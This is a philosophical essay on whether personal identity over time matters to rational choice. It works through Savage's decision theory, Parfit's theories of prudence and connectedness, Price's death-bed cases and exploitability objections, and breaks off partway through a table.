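# Personal identity over time and rational choice: do an agent's future selves count in its present decisions?

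## What decision theory assumes and what theories of personal identity say

Personal identity over time is the relation that makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century about what this relation consists in, and some deny that it ever holds. Decision theory, which philosophers, economists and statisticians all study, concerns how an agent should choose, given her beliefs and values, when she does not know how things will turn out. The two subjects meet because the benefits of many choices come later. Philosophers disagree about whether the person who receives those benefits is the person who chose, and whether the answer should affect the choice.

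A woman of thirty has $10,000 to spare, which she can put into a pension or spend on six months of travel. If she saves it, a woman of seventy will live in comfort instead of being short of money. The older woman will have the same name and fingerprints, but only a small share of the younger woman's present memories and quite possibly different tastes. We would ordinarily say that the saver is providing for her own old age. But where, if anywhere, does the woman of seventy appear in a decision-theoretic calculation of what the younger woman should do?

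### Acts, states and outcomes

In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage described every decision in terms of states, outcomes and acts. A state is a description of the world that includes everything relevant, and the agent does not know which state is the true one. An outcome (Savage's word is "consequence") is what happens if she does a certain thing in a certain state. An act is just a pairing of each state with an outcome. In Savage's example, five good eggs are in a bowl and a sixth, which may be rotten, is beside it. Breaking the sixth into the bowl is the act that yields a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten.

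The expected utility of an act is the sum, over the possible states, of each state's probability times the value the agent now puts on what the act brings about in it:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{s} p(s) \cdot u(A(s))$$

Here p(s) is the probability the agent assigns to state s, A(s) is the outcome of act A in that state, and u is the value, or utility, she attaches to that outcome. In Savage's version of classical decision theory, a rational agent's preferences among acts are consistent with maximising this sum.

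Suppose the saver thinks she has a 0.8 chance of reaching seventy, and suppose that nothing else is uncertain. Her values might be these:

| | Lives to seventy (0.8) | Dies before retiring (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | comfortable old age: 100 | a niece inherits the money: 10 | 82 |
| Travel | travel, then a poor old age: 30 | travel: 50 | 34 |

The 30 is 50 for the travel minus 20 for the poverty that follows. The expected value of saving is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82, and that of travelling is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 50 = 34, so she should save.

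The woman of seventy is part of what two entries in the table describe, but every number measures what an outcome is worth to the woman of thirty on the day she chooses. The 100, for example, is the value she places on the older woman's comfort, not how much the older woman will enjoy it. If the thirty-year-old gives half as much weight to whatever happens to the older woman, the 100 becomes 50, the 20 becomes 10, and both acts come out at 42. At any lower weight travel comes out ahead, and the arithmetic is equally sound whichever weight she uses.

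Savage meant the framework to be this broad. He allowed an outcome to involve anything the agent could care about, including money, health, the well-being of other people and the will of God. His theory also makes "no formal reference to time". The agent decides "now", once and for all, on a plan that covers every contingency. Savage thought this absurd as literal advice, since nobody can plan even a picnic that way, but he defended it as the right ideal to study. The formula therefore requires only the agent's point of view at the moment of choice, and the philosopher Huw Price (2018), in *Decisions, Decisions*, concludes that she need not have a future self at all.

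### What Savage's theorem shows

Savage started from preferences alone and asked what they would have to be like to fit the rule of maximizing expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out his conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two acts, and her ranking must not run in a circle. If two acts have the same result in some state, that shared result must not affect her preference between them, which Savage called the sure-thing principle. How good an outcome is must not depend on the state in which it occurs. The remaining conditions are more technical. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet all the conditions, there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one scale of utility apart from the choice of zero and unit, on which she prefers one act to another if and only if its expected utility is higher.

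So she need not calculate or have any numbers in mind. Philosophers dispute whether the numbers describe anything real in her mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the derived probabilities and utilities need not match her actual beliefs and desires, though such a match may be the best explanation of her preferences. Not everyone accepts the conditions as requirements of rationality, either. The saver may have no settled view on how travel at thirty ranks against comfort at seventy, and many philosophers hold that rationality does not require her to form one.

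The zero and unit of the utility scale are arbitrary, so we cannot use it to compare how much two people gain from something without further assumptions. The same must be true of the woman of thirty and the woman of seventy. We could derive a scale from each woman's preferences, but the theorem gives no way to convert one scale into the other. Anyone who thinks the saver should balance her own good against the older woman's therefore needs a common measure from outside the theorem.

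Identity can still enter the calculation through the description of the outcomes. Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports the philosopher James Joyce's rule that the description of an outcome must mention any circumstance whose presence or absence would change how much the agent likes it. If the saver would care whether the comfortable woman of seventy is herself or a stranger with her name, the table must list these as two outcomes. Otherwise it can list just one. John Broome has a stricter rule, on which two outcomes count as different only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. On Broome's rule, it is not enough that the saver cares. Caring about identity as such must also be reasonable, and no theorem about coherent preferences will settle whether it is.

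### Three theories of what to aim at

Coherence is a weak standard, and most people expect more from an account of rational choice. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which shaped much of the later debate, Derek Parfit compares three kinds of theory that offer more.

According to the self-interest theory, the rational act is the one that makes the agent's own life as a whole go best. Its supporters disagree about whether a good life consists in happiness, the fulfilment of the person's desires, or having certain goods, such as knowledge and liberty, whether or not the person wants them. They all give equal weight to every part of the future, so a later benefit may count for less because it is less certain, but not merely because it is later.

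On the present-aim theory, the rational act is the one that best serves what the agent cares about at the time of choice. The simplest version appeals to the desires she actually has. Another appeals to the desires she would have if she knew the facts and thought clearly. Parfit favours a critical version, on which some patterns of concern are open to rational criticism even when they don't rest on a false belief. His example is a man who minds pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday just because the agony will be on a Tuesday.

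An impartial theory ranks acts by the good of everyone affected, with no extra weight for the agent. Parfit's own third candidate is morality, which is broader than impartial theory because many moral theories allow or require people to favour their families.

All three theories can use the formula. A self-interest theorist lets u stand for how well the agent's whole life goes, a present-aim theorist for what she now cares about, and an impartial theorist for the total good of all concerned. The last use is common. Thoma notes that many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that agents should maximise expected moral goodness. The theories differ on what the saver should do. If comfort at seventy would make her life go better than travel at thirty, then on the self-interest theory she must save, whatever she feels about old age. On the simple version of the present-aim theory,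 she should save only if she now cares enough about her old age. On an impartial theory, perhaps the money should go to a stranger who needs it more than she does at either age.

Classical decision theory defines utility as what the agent *now* values, but this doesn't establish the present-aim theory, which makes the further claim that rationality requires only that she act on those values. A self-interest theorist can accept every line of Savage's proof and still hold that a saver who gives her older self half weight has coherent but foolish preferences. It is also a mistake to read self-interest into the formula by taking utility to be the agent's own pleasure, as the early utilitarians did. Thoma points out that nobody could then rationally make another person happier if doing so reduced their own pleasure. Partly for this reason, modern writers who take utility to be something real in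 the mind usually treat it as strength of desire or preference.

Parfit thought the self-interest theory the weakest of the three. One objection is a case he calls *My Heroic Death*, in which a man who knows all the facts chooses a painful death to save several other people. The choice is worse for him, but it is hard to see why it should make him irrational. Parfit also objected to the theory's structure, which Richard Yetter Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, explains by picturing the person deliberating as a momentary self. The self-interest theorist holds that this self need not give up anything for other people but must make sacrifices for the selves that come after it. Parfit argued that a theory should treat the two cases alike. Chappell finds this persuasive, and adds that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject the self-interest theory.

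But the theorist's obvious reply is that those later selves are the agent and other people are not. The strength of that reply depends on what makes those later selves the agent.

### What makes a later person the same person

The relation in question is numerical identity, which means being one thing rather than two. People may say that someone who converts to Catholicism is "a different person", but there is still one person, who has changed. Philosophers call a person as he or she is at one time a *person-stage*, or sometimes a time-slice. The thirty-year-old on the day she signs the pension form is one example. Using the term does not commit anyone to the view that people are made up of stages, as a football match is made up of its two halves, although some philosophers hold that view. Theories of personal identity try to say what must hold between a stage at thirty and a stage at seventy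 for both to be stages of the same person.

One answer is that identity is a *further fact*, which is all-or-nothing and goes beyond any physical or psychological relation between the stages. In the best-known version, each person is a soul. Others don't believe in souls but still think identity is something beyond bodies and minds. On either version, we can expect a definite yes or no answer to whether the woman of seventy is the saver, even if nobody could find it out.

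*Reductionists* deny this. They hold that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological relations between earlier and later stages. Parfit borrows a comparison from Hume, who likened the soul to a commonwealth. France exists, but its existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. Questions about when a nation began or ended can lack a definite answer, and reductionists accept that the same may be true of people.

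Theories of personal identity disagree about which relations make someone the same person over time. On accounts of bodily continuity, a person lasts as long as the right living thing does. Some supporters take this to be the whole organism, while Parfit's version requires only that enough of the brain survive to be the brain of a living person. The two versions agree in ordinary life but give different answers if surgeons move a brain into a new body. Someone who identifies people with organisms has to say that the patient stays behind with an empty head, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* reports that defenders of the view generally admit this sounds odd.

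Accounts of psychological continuity avoid that result, and most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century have held one. The simplest is a memory test, by which a past person is you if you can now remember an experience she had. Thomas Reid objected in the eighteenth century that a person can forget earlier experiences and still be the same person. In the encyclopedia's version of his objection, a student pays a library fine, a middle-aged lawyer remembers paying it, and an old woman remembers the law career but nothing of her youth. By the memory test, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student. That is impossible, because if x is y and y is z, then x is z.

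Parfit's repair uses two relations. *Connectedness* consists of direct psychological links between two person-stages, such as memory, intention and character. For example, on Tuesday the saver remembers Monday's lunch and carries out the plan she made over it. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when the number of links across a day is at least half the number that hold across a day in nearly everyone's life. *Continuity* consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The woman of seventy remembers little of being thirty, but on each day in between she was strongly connected to herself the day before. Identity cannot consist in strong connectedness, because that fades over the decades, as Reid's objection relies on it doing, but it might consist in continuity, which does not fade in this way. Philosophers still disagree about what has to cause the links. Some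 think the chain must run through the same living brain, while others, including Parfit, would accept any reliable process that produced the same links.

*Fission* is a problem even for accounts based on continuity. In fission, two or more later people are each related to the original person as someone normally is to their earlier self. For example, surgeons might put the two halves of one brain into two different bodies, and two people would wake up remembering the same childhood. They cannot both be the original, since they are two people and the original was one. Parfit therefore adds to both the physical and the psychological account the condition that there must be no rival candidate for being the original person.

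The more radical *no-survival view* holds that nobody present at one time is ever present at a later one in the sense that self-concern presupposes. Most reductionists disagree, because they think that people do last, as France does. A philosopher could reach the no-survival view by accepting that real survival would require a further fact and then denying that there are any such facts. The idea is much older than the current debate. In *Can you be selfish without a self?*, Jared Moore and Gottlieb quote the Buddhist poet Shantideva, who calls it an error to think "It's me who will experience it", because one being dies and another is born. Shantideva used this idea for a practical purpose, to argue that if I guard against a future pain that will not be mine, I have no excuse for ignoring other people's pain now.

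### Why care about her?

Shantideva's argument moves from a claim about who will exist to a claim about whom to care for, and that step needs its own defence. What makes a later person the same as an earlier one is a different question from why the earlier one should care about her. The saver already cares about someone else, her niece. It is harder to say whether the special concern she has for herself, which even a thoroughly selfish person has, could reasonably extend to someone who is not her. In the encyclopedia's example, surgeons are about to put your brain into my head, and whoever wakes up will be in terrible pain unless one of us pays a large sum beforehand. If we are both entirely selfish, which of us has reason to pay?

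If identity is what gives a reason for self-concern, the answer depends on which of us the patient will be. But one can also think that the patient will be me, because the organism is mine, and that you have reason to pay, because the memories and plans are yours. Gurba (2023) reports in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?* that Eric Olson and David Shoemaker both consider numerical identity irrelevant to self-concern and moral responsibility. Olson thinks our persistence is a biological matter, which allows psychological continuity to be what matters practically. Parfit also separates identity from what justifies self-concern, mainly because of fission. Gurba himself argues that every account of identity has ethical implications. If Olson, Shoemaker and Parfit are right, the saver could learn for certain that the woman of seventy will be her and still not know how much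 that woman's comfort should weigh.

John Locke had answered both questions at once. In the chapter on identity that he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, he argued that consciousness unites a person's life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, he also thought the identity it creates grounds both responsibility for the past and concern for the future. Joseph Butler attacked the account in 1736. He called it a "wonderful mistake" to define identity by consciousness, since being conscious of a past act as one's own already presupposes that one is the person who did it. His practical objection was aimed mainly at followers who had carried Locke's idea further than Locke did. If a person lasts only as long as a moment's consciousness, he argued, then another self will have replaced today's by tomorrow, and nobody has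 reason to care about what tomorrow will bring. Butler thought this absurd enough to refute the view. He assumed, however, that only strict identity could give a person reason to care about tomorrow. A Lockean who rejects that assumption avoids the absurd conclusion, but then has to explain what else could give the saver a reason to provide for a woman of seventy.

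## A dying person's decision: choosing for a future one will not see

People who know they are dying can still make decisions well or badly. Imagine a woman with a week to live and an eight-year-old grandson. She can leave him government bonds, which will pay for a modest education, or shares in one small company. By the time he is eighteen, the shares will either pay for a much better education or be worth nothing. She doesn't believe in an afterlife, so she doesn't expect to experience any of this. She still has two acts to choose between, is unsure which state of the world is the true one, and cares about the outcomes. Most people would agree that her choice matters even though she won't be there to see the result.

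In the fourth section of his paper, Price argues from cases of this kind that personal identity is irrelevant to classical decision theory. An agent must care about the outcomes of her acts, but she need not experience them. She might care about her own later experiences, but also about other things, such as her grandson's education.

### What a bet reveals

Price begins with what we can learn about someone from the bets she would accept. Suppose the grandmother would be indifferent between the bonds and the shares if the company had a 50% chance of success. If we give worthless shares a value of zero, the better education must be worth twice as much to her as the modest one. The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, explains that in decision theory, calling one outcome "twice as valuable" as another means that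 a 50% chance of it is as good as the certainty of the other.

At eighteen, the grandson might want an 80% chance of success before he gave up the bonds, in which case the better education would be worth only 1.25 times as much to him as the bonds. Her bets measure only her own ratio, which is 2. In Price's example, the outcome is that a child is happy at some future time, and the agent's bets reveal how much that happiness is worth to the agent now, whatever it is worth to the child. Price then replaces the child with a later stage of the agent, and nothing else in the example has to change. We could not learn from the saver's bets, or from the figures in her table, how the woman of seventy values her own comfort.

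Price then imagines a race of creatures who live so briefly that all their decisions are like our death-bed decisions. Each creature prefers some futures to others, thinks some states of the world more probable than others, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. If the no-survival view is true, we are in the same position. Someone who accepts that view is sure that she will experience none of the possible futures, but she can still wonder which of them will happen, and the probabilities in the expected utility formula measure only that uncertainty.

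An agent with time for only one choice can still have the preferences that Savage's theorem requires. The theorem assumes a ranking of every pair of acts, but nobody lives long enough to face all those choices. Wallace points out that decision theory concerns the preferences an agent would have if a choice came up. He has a definite preference between running the World Bank and helping to run Al-Qaeda, for example, although he doesn't expect anyone to offer him the two jobs.

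Savage's definition of a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person" seems to be a problem for Price. Savage even suggests calling consequences states of the person, as opposed to states of the world, and the grandson's education is hardly a state of a woman who has been dead for ten years. But Savage also counts other people's well-being as a consequence, so he can't have meant the definition very strictly. More importantly, his proof doesn't depend on it, because none of his conditions on preference requires the agent to be alive when the consequence arrives. Price is right about the mathematics, even if Savage was thinking of an ordinary person making an everyday decision.

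### The man who will come back as a child

If decision theory can do without survival, does survival add anything when it does occur? Price tests this with a dying man whose choice will affect the happiness of a group of children. Price gives no figures, but suppose there are three children and two options:

| | First child | Second child | Third child | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
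| Option B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |

The man knows exactly what each option will do. He cares only about the children's total happiness, so he chooses A. Then he learns that he will come back after his death as one of the three children. He is 80% sure that he will be the third child, and he gives each of the others a 10% chance. Price considers three ways the news might affect the choice.

Perhaps the man will wake up in a child's body with his old outlook, still caring about all three children equally. He will then live to enjoy the result of his choice, but option A will be worth 15 to him whichever child he turns out to be. The expected value of A is therefore 0.1 × 15 + 0.1 × 15 + 0.8 × 15 = 15, and by the same reasoning B is worth 12. Any other probabilities would give the same values.

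Or perhaps he will wake up with the child's own preferences and care only about his own happiness. If he is the third child and has chosen A, he will be miserable and will wish he had chosen B. But he knew before he heard the news that A would leave a child miserable, and he had already included that child's happiness of 0 in the total of 15. He should still choose A unless he now takes the change in preferences as a reason to abandon his concern for the whole group. Price adds that a man whose outlook changes like this doesn't survive in any sense that matters here. But people often survive a change of heart, and Price doesn't need such a strong claim. His argument works as long as the later preferences don't count in the present decision unless the man now wants them to.

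John Broome supports this weaker claim in a paper on a different subject, the comparison of different people's well-being. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993), he warns against confusing what causes a preference with what the preference is about. He imagines that someone's taste for comfort (c) and excitement (e) depends on her age (t) in this way:

$$U = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1 - \frac{t}{100}\right)\log e$$

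We can't tell from the formula's scores whether she wants to be older, because her age only causes her preferences. With natural logarithms, a life with 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement scores 3.81 when she is thirty and 3.97 when she is seventy. If we multiply the whole formula by 100/t, it still ranks every mixture of comfort and excitement in the same order at each age, but the score for this life now falls from 12.70 at thirty to 5.68 at seventy. Broome also gives an example from his own life. He would rather be an academic than a financial adviser, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He recognises that with a financial adviser's character he would not value knowledge as he does, but he values it now, so he prefers the academic life. The dying man can reason in the same way. Life as the third child would cause him to prefer B, but this gives him no reason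 to prefer B now unless he already cares about satisfying that later preference.

In Price's remaining version, the news changes the man's preference from the start, so that he no longer cares about the total but only about the child he will become. The expected value of A is 0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.8 × 0, or 1.5, while B is certain to give him 4, so he chooses B. The probabilities do matter here. He expects to come back in all three versions, but he changes his choice only in this one, because only in this one has his present preference changed.

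The change can also be partial. Suppose he cares about all three children but gives extra weight to the one he will become. With these figures, he switches from A to B when he gives that child's happiness more than 2.2 times the weight he gives each of the others'. The probabilities also affect the choice. If he thought he was equally likely to become any of the three, he would choose A even if he were wholly selfish, because A would be worth 5 to him and B only 4.

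To show that the uncertainty need not concern the self, Price changes the story so that nobody comes back and only one of the children will live to the relevant time, though the man doesn't know which. If he cares about the happiness of whichever child survives, and gives the third child an 80% chance of being the survivor and the others 10% each, his calculation gives the same results as the selfish man's, 1.5 for A and 4 for B. He needs probabilities because only one of the children he cares about will still be alive, and it makes no difference that this child won't be him.

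He could prefer B even without rebirth or uncertainty, because he cares about the child who gets nothing. If he values each child's happiness at its square root, so that the first few units count most, A comes to about 5.45 and B to 6. Some concerns about fairness are harder to express in this way. Price mentions a parent who can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would think the second will is worse because it is unjust, although it leaves no child with less. If more money is better for each child, no sum of separate values for the children can rank the second will lower. But the parent can treat the whole division as a single outcome, assign it any value she likes, and use that value in the formula.

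### Does an outcome include who one is?

A man who cares only about the child he will become needs more states in his decision table than one who cares about the total. He needs a separate state for coming back as each of the three children, because it matters to him which one he will be. A critic of Price could object that this brings personal identity into decision theory after all.

Price can reply that it enters the man's decision only as something he happens to care about, just as the company's success enters the grandmother's. But it is less clear what the three states are. Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman consider a related puzzle in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016). In their example, Makena would rather be herself and eat meat than be Laurence and eat fish. The second alternative can't be a world in which Makena is Laurence, because they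 are two people and Makena knows that no such world is possible.

Their solution uses two examples about belief. In one, the philosopher John Perry sees that someone in a supermarket is spilling sugar, but he straightens the sack in his own cart only when he realises that he is the one making the mess. In the other, which comes from David Lewis, a madman called Heimson believes that he himself is Hume, although he may know that Heimson is not Hume. A description of the world that doesn't specify which person in it is oneself leaves out what Perry discovers and what Heimson gets wrong. Greaves and Lederman therefore use *centred worlds*, each of which is a possible world together with one individual in it and, strictly speaking, a time. Makena prefers the world in which she eats meat, with herself at the centre, to the world in which Laurence eats fish, with Laurence at the centre. She can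 have this preference without doubting who she is, since people often prefer things that they know are not the case.

Centred worlds give us a legitimate way to include who one is in an outcome. Greaves and Lederman think that even ordinary preferences include it, because when we say that Makena prefers meat, we usually mean that she prefers being herself and eating meat. But centred worlds don't give the dying man quite what he needs. When he chooses, he already knows that he is the old man in the bed, but he is unsure which child he will *become*. Putting the third child at the centre of a world doesn't settle whether that child is the old man come back, which depends on some relation between the two of them.

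Theories of personal identity therefore matter to him. If he has a soul that will pass into one of the children, there are three different states, and he can sensibly be 80% sure of one of them. On a reductionist view, the probability must be about some physical or psychological link, such as the old man's memories turning up in the child. If the child will wake with its own memories, character and brain, a reductionist will say that the three supposed states are one and the same. Price allows for this when he says that decision theory puts no limit on what agents care about except that it be real. The man can't work out what to value from a theory of identity, but he might conclude from one that the thing he was trying to value doesn't exist. He would then have to decide again based on what does exist, and he might well go back to the total.

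Price's target is a version of many-worlds decision theory on which an agent who knows that every possible outcome will happen can still be uncertain which of them she will see. He objects that this theory is less general than the classical one, because it must reject the no-survival view and does not directly apply to people on their deathbeds. In a footnote, he acknowledges that Wallace might disagree. Wallace remarks in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* (2005) that this uncertainty "need not be linked to first-person expectations", so whether there will be a sea battle tomorrow might be as uncertain as what I will see. Price replies that supporters of the view then spend far too much time on personal identity, since the only "I" who matters to classical decision theory is the one who exists at the time of decision. Classical theory therefore uses the present agent's values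 but leaves open whose good those values concern.

Wallace's remark helps with the death bed case, since an admiral who will die tonight can be unsure about tomorrow's battle. But it helps by making the uncertainty independent of the admiral's survival, which is how Price already thinks uncertainty works in the classical theory. In the same passage, Wallace also bases the uncertainty on future selves. He argues that people normally expect to become their future self, so someone who will have several should expect to become one of them. The admiral will have no future self by then, so his uncertainty needs a different explanation.

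### Which preferences are reasonable?

Price also says it would be absurd to suggest that rationality requires the dying man to choose according to the happiness of the child he will become. In Price's view, it requires him to act on what matters to him now, which may or may not include his own future.

A self-interest theorist would not find the suggestion absurd. If the man will be one of the children, B offers him better prospects, by 4 to 1.5, and the self-interest theory requires him to choose it however much he cares about the total. An impartial theorist who wants the greatest total happiness will tell him to choose A. A present-aim theorist must first ask what the man cares about. Price's statement of what rationality requires is in effect the simplest form of the present-aim theory. It works for agents who have no future self, but it doesn't follow that agents who have one may reasonably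 ignore that self.

The formula rules out very little. Parfit imagines a man who cares greatly about everyone living less than a mile from his home, and gives generously if they suffer a fire or a flood, but won't help people who live a mile and a quarter away. Suppose the dying man has a more extreme version of this attitude, and only the third child lives beyond the line. He will value A at 15 and B at 8, and his preferences will be coherent. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational, like indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, because it draws an arbitrary line. His critical present-aim theory excludes both. The theory leaves open whether some concerns, such as concern for other people's needs, are rationally required, and one could argue that concern for one's own future is also required.

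Even that would not show that the dying man is wrong to keep to A. He doesn't neglect the child he will become, since he gives its happiness the same weight as the other children's. To show that he is irrational, a critic would have to argue that, on these figures, he must give that child's happiness more than 2.2 times as much weight as any other child's. Most of us expect people to favour themselves and forgive them for it, but it is much harder to say what mistake someone makes by being impartial.

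Wallace's reply to Price, in the same conference volume, addresses a later part of Price's paper, where Price argues that an agent with many successors should be fair to them and not simply add up their gains and losses. Wallace answers that such an agent can keep the formula and make bad outcomes count for much more, and Papineau and Rowe agree with him in *The MWI and Distributive Justice* (2023). Wallace also says in passing that agents prefer one choice to another because they are concerned about the interests of their future self or selves. This can't be right as a general account of decisions, because the grandmother has no future self and still chooses between the bonds and the shares. He makes a better point elsewhere in the chapter when he says that rational action takes time and becomes impossible if the stages of a person's life are constantly in conflict. A short-lived creature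 can rank long plans as well as anyone, but it needs somebody else to carry them out.

In *Reasons without Persons*, Brian Hedden defends a position close to Price's but goes further. He argues that, for judging rationality, the relation between two stages of one person is no different in kind from the relation between two people. What you are like at other times has no special role in what rationality requires of you now. According to James Lenman's critical review, *Reasons without Humans*, one of the book's two central claims is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. Price's argument about the formula doesn't depend on a claim that strong. If Hedden is right, a woman who starts a pension at thirty and cashes it in at forty need not be more irrational, at either age, than a grandmother who leaves bonds to a boy who sells them.

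## The young spender: caring less about a distant and different self

In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) describes a young man who spends his money even though he knows that investing it would bring him greater benefits later and that he will be poor when he is old. He cares less about himself in old age because he expects to have a different character and different ambitions by then, and so feels only weakly connected to his older self. He does not care less simply because old age is far off.

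Parfit gives no figures, but suppose the spending benefits the young man by 20 and the resulting poverty harms the old man by 50, measured on the same scale. If the young man gives that harm a weight of 0.3, it counts for only 15, and he will prefer to spend. Like the saver who gives her older self half weight, he breaks no rule of classical decision theory. On the self-interest theory he is irrational, because his life as a whole will go worse by 30. Parfit thinks this charge of irrationality fails if reductionism is true.

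### Equal concern and Parfit's two premises

The young man violates a requirement of equal concern, which says that a rational person cares equally about all parts of his future, apart from uncertainty. Parfit takes this requirement from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who wrote that his feelings in a year's time should be "just as important to me as my feelings next minute", if he could forecast them equally well. Economists of the period also distinguished uncertainty from a preference for the present. As Callender explains in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, W. S. Jevons multiplied the value of a future pleasure by its probability and then by a separate factor for this preference. Jevons thought that a person of perfect good sense would use only the probability. Arthur Pigou blamed the preference on a "faulty telescopic faculty", as if later pleasures looked small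 only because they were far away.

The young man accurately foresees how poor his older self will be, and Parfit is willing to grant that mere distance in time is no reason to care less about that poverty.

Parfit also admits that reductionism doesn't refute equal concern by itself. Someone who stops believing in a further fact may come to think that identity matters less than she used to think, but still more than anything else. He rejects Butler's claim that without a further fact we would have no reason for self-concern. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a person must care about his future because it is his, and then relies on two premises.

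The argument has two premises. The first, from reductionism, is that the old man is the same person as the young man only because certain relations hold between them, and one of these, connectedness, comes in degrees. The second is a general principle that if a relation matters, a person is not irrational to give it less weight where it is weaker. For example, we care less about a slight friendship than a close one, and blame people less for slight complicity in a crime. Together, the premises imply that the young man isn't irrational if he cares less about the part of his life to which he is less connected.

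This discount depends on connectedness rather than time. Parfit thinks it would seldom apply to the near future, because he may be as closely connected to himself in five months, or even five years, as to himself in five minutes. Sometimes it would even favour the later date. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, imagines someone whose personality is about to change because of a hormonal disorder that will mostly wear off within a week. Her present self may be more closely connected to her self after the disorder than to her self during it.

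Parfit claims that a reductionist who wants to keep equal concern must hold that it is *always* irrational to think an important relation matters less because it holds to a lesser degree. He doubts that many people could believe this. But the reductionist needs the claim only for one relation. A mother may have less in common with one son than with the other, and most people would think this a poor reason to worry less when he is ill. The reductionist can say that the young man should think of his old age in the same way, but she then has to explain why degrees don't matter here when they matter in friendship. The obvious explanation is that the old man will be just as much him.

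### Relatives and nations

Every part of a person's future is equally his. If he must care about his future because it is his, it seems he should care equally about all of it.

Parfit compares this with the claim that all of a person's relatives are equally her relatives. In one sense they are, because the relatives of her relatives are her relatives too. Since Darwin we have known that these include birds, so in this sense birds are as much her relatives as her children are. But if she leaves more of her money to her children than to her cousins, the cousins can't object that they are equally her relatives, because closeness comes in degrees and her children are *closer* relatives.

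Parfit recognises that the comparison doesn't quite answer the objection. Some relatives are closer than others, but all parts of the young man's future are equally his. Parfit replies that we have to consider time. Identity is a relation that everything has to itself, and it can't have degrees. But the young man can only be concerned at a particular time about himself at other times. If reductionism is true, a set of relations links him now to himself at those times, and some of them are weaker over longer periods.

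The comparison between people and nations also applies here. Saxon England and Tudor England were equally England, but today's England may have closer links to one than to the other in its people, culture and political system. Nobody thinks that an underlying England must also have lasted unchanged and that it matters far more than these links. For a reductionist, it is true in the same sense that the old man will be just as much the young man, and as little follows from this as from the fact that both Englands were equally England.

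Parfit accepts that the objection would succeed if identity were a further fact, because losing memories or ambitions could not then make old age any less the young man's concern. He therefore addresses his argument to reductionists, who he thinks are in the minority.

### Wrong instead of irrational

Parfit argues that the young man may care less about his old age, not that he *ought* to. This permission is all Parfit needs to reject the requirement of equal concern, which says that discounting is irrational. With some relations, we can reasonably ignore differences of degree above a certain threshold, and one could hold that people in real life are always connected enough to their later selves to justify equal concern. Parfit thinks a future person must matter less only if we have hardly any connection with them. So a young woman who saves just as Sidgwick would wish is not making a mistake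 either.

One could try to save the self-interest theory by allowing a person to care less about the parts of his future to which he is less connected, while still requiring him to care mainly about his own future. Parfit calls this Revised Prudence, and points out that it gives up the original theory's central claim that it is irrational to do what one knows will be worse for oneself.

Parfit still thinks the young man can be criticized. He considers imprudence regrettable and often tragic, as in the case of smoking, and suggests that we should perhaps call it morally wrong. Viewed impartially, the young man makes a bad exchange by imposing a burden of 50 to gain a benefit of 20, even though the burden will fall on him. Traditional morality included a few duties to oneself, such as the duty to develop one's talents, but no general duty to avoid such exchanges. Parfit thinks this was partly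 because people already considered them irrational. Some people defend paternalistic policies such as compulsory pensions because they stop us from acting irrationally. If Parfit is right, these policies may instead stop us from acting immorally, and he leaves open whether this makes the case for compulsion stronger or weaker.

Even the claim that we are permitted to care less about future selves who are less connected to us needs some support. Podgorski discusses a case that the philosopher Jeff McMahan offers for it. A woman of twenty has a disease that will kill her within five years. A treatment would give her about sixty more years of good life, but it would erase her memories and completely change her character and values. McMahan expects most people to doubt that accepting it would be rational. If they do, they may be discounting the welfare of the woman she would become. Podgorski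 doesn't share the doubt, but sees another explanation for it. The woman has projects and people she loves, and she would do more for them in five years as she is than in sixty years as someone who has forgotten them. She can favour her present aims without thinking that the later woman's pleasures and pains matter any less.

Podgorski tests the two explanations with a case about pain alone. Jekyll needs an agonising operation. It will last one hour if he has it as himself, or two if he has it during a day on a drug that suppresses his memories and changes his personality. If he may give the drugged Jekyll's pain less than half the usual weight, he may choose the two-hour operation. Podgorski thinks it fairly clear that he should choose the one-hour operation. Parfit could answer that choosing the longer operation would be morally wrong rather than irrational, but this doesn't seem to capture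 Jekyll's mistake.

The young spender's old age will involve both kinds of loss. If he refuses to save for a golf club he would now find ridiculous, he is only declining to pay for an aim he doesn't share. But the old man may also be cold and hungry, and people usually still mind that after their ambitions change. The case for a connectedness discount is much weaker for food and warmth, which are the things people most need to save for.

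### Paying twice for the same thing

In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) argues that someone who discounts for weak connections is exploitable, meaning she will accept a series of choices that together leave her worse off by her own standards. This objection doesn't rely on intuitions about pain.

Suppose the young man gives a weight of 1 to benefits now, 0.5 to benefits one period ahead and 0.4 to benefits two periods ahead. He is due to receive 9 units of well-being in period 1. A dealer offers to replace them with 12 units in period 2, for a fee of 0.1. In period 1, the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for the same fee.

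| Time of choice | 9 units in period 1 | 12 units in period 2 | His decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.5 × 9 = 4.5 | 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 | pays 0.1 to swap the 9 for the 12 |
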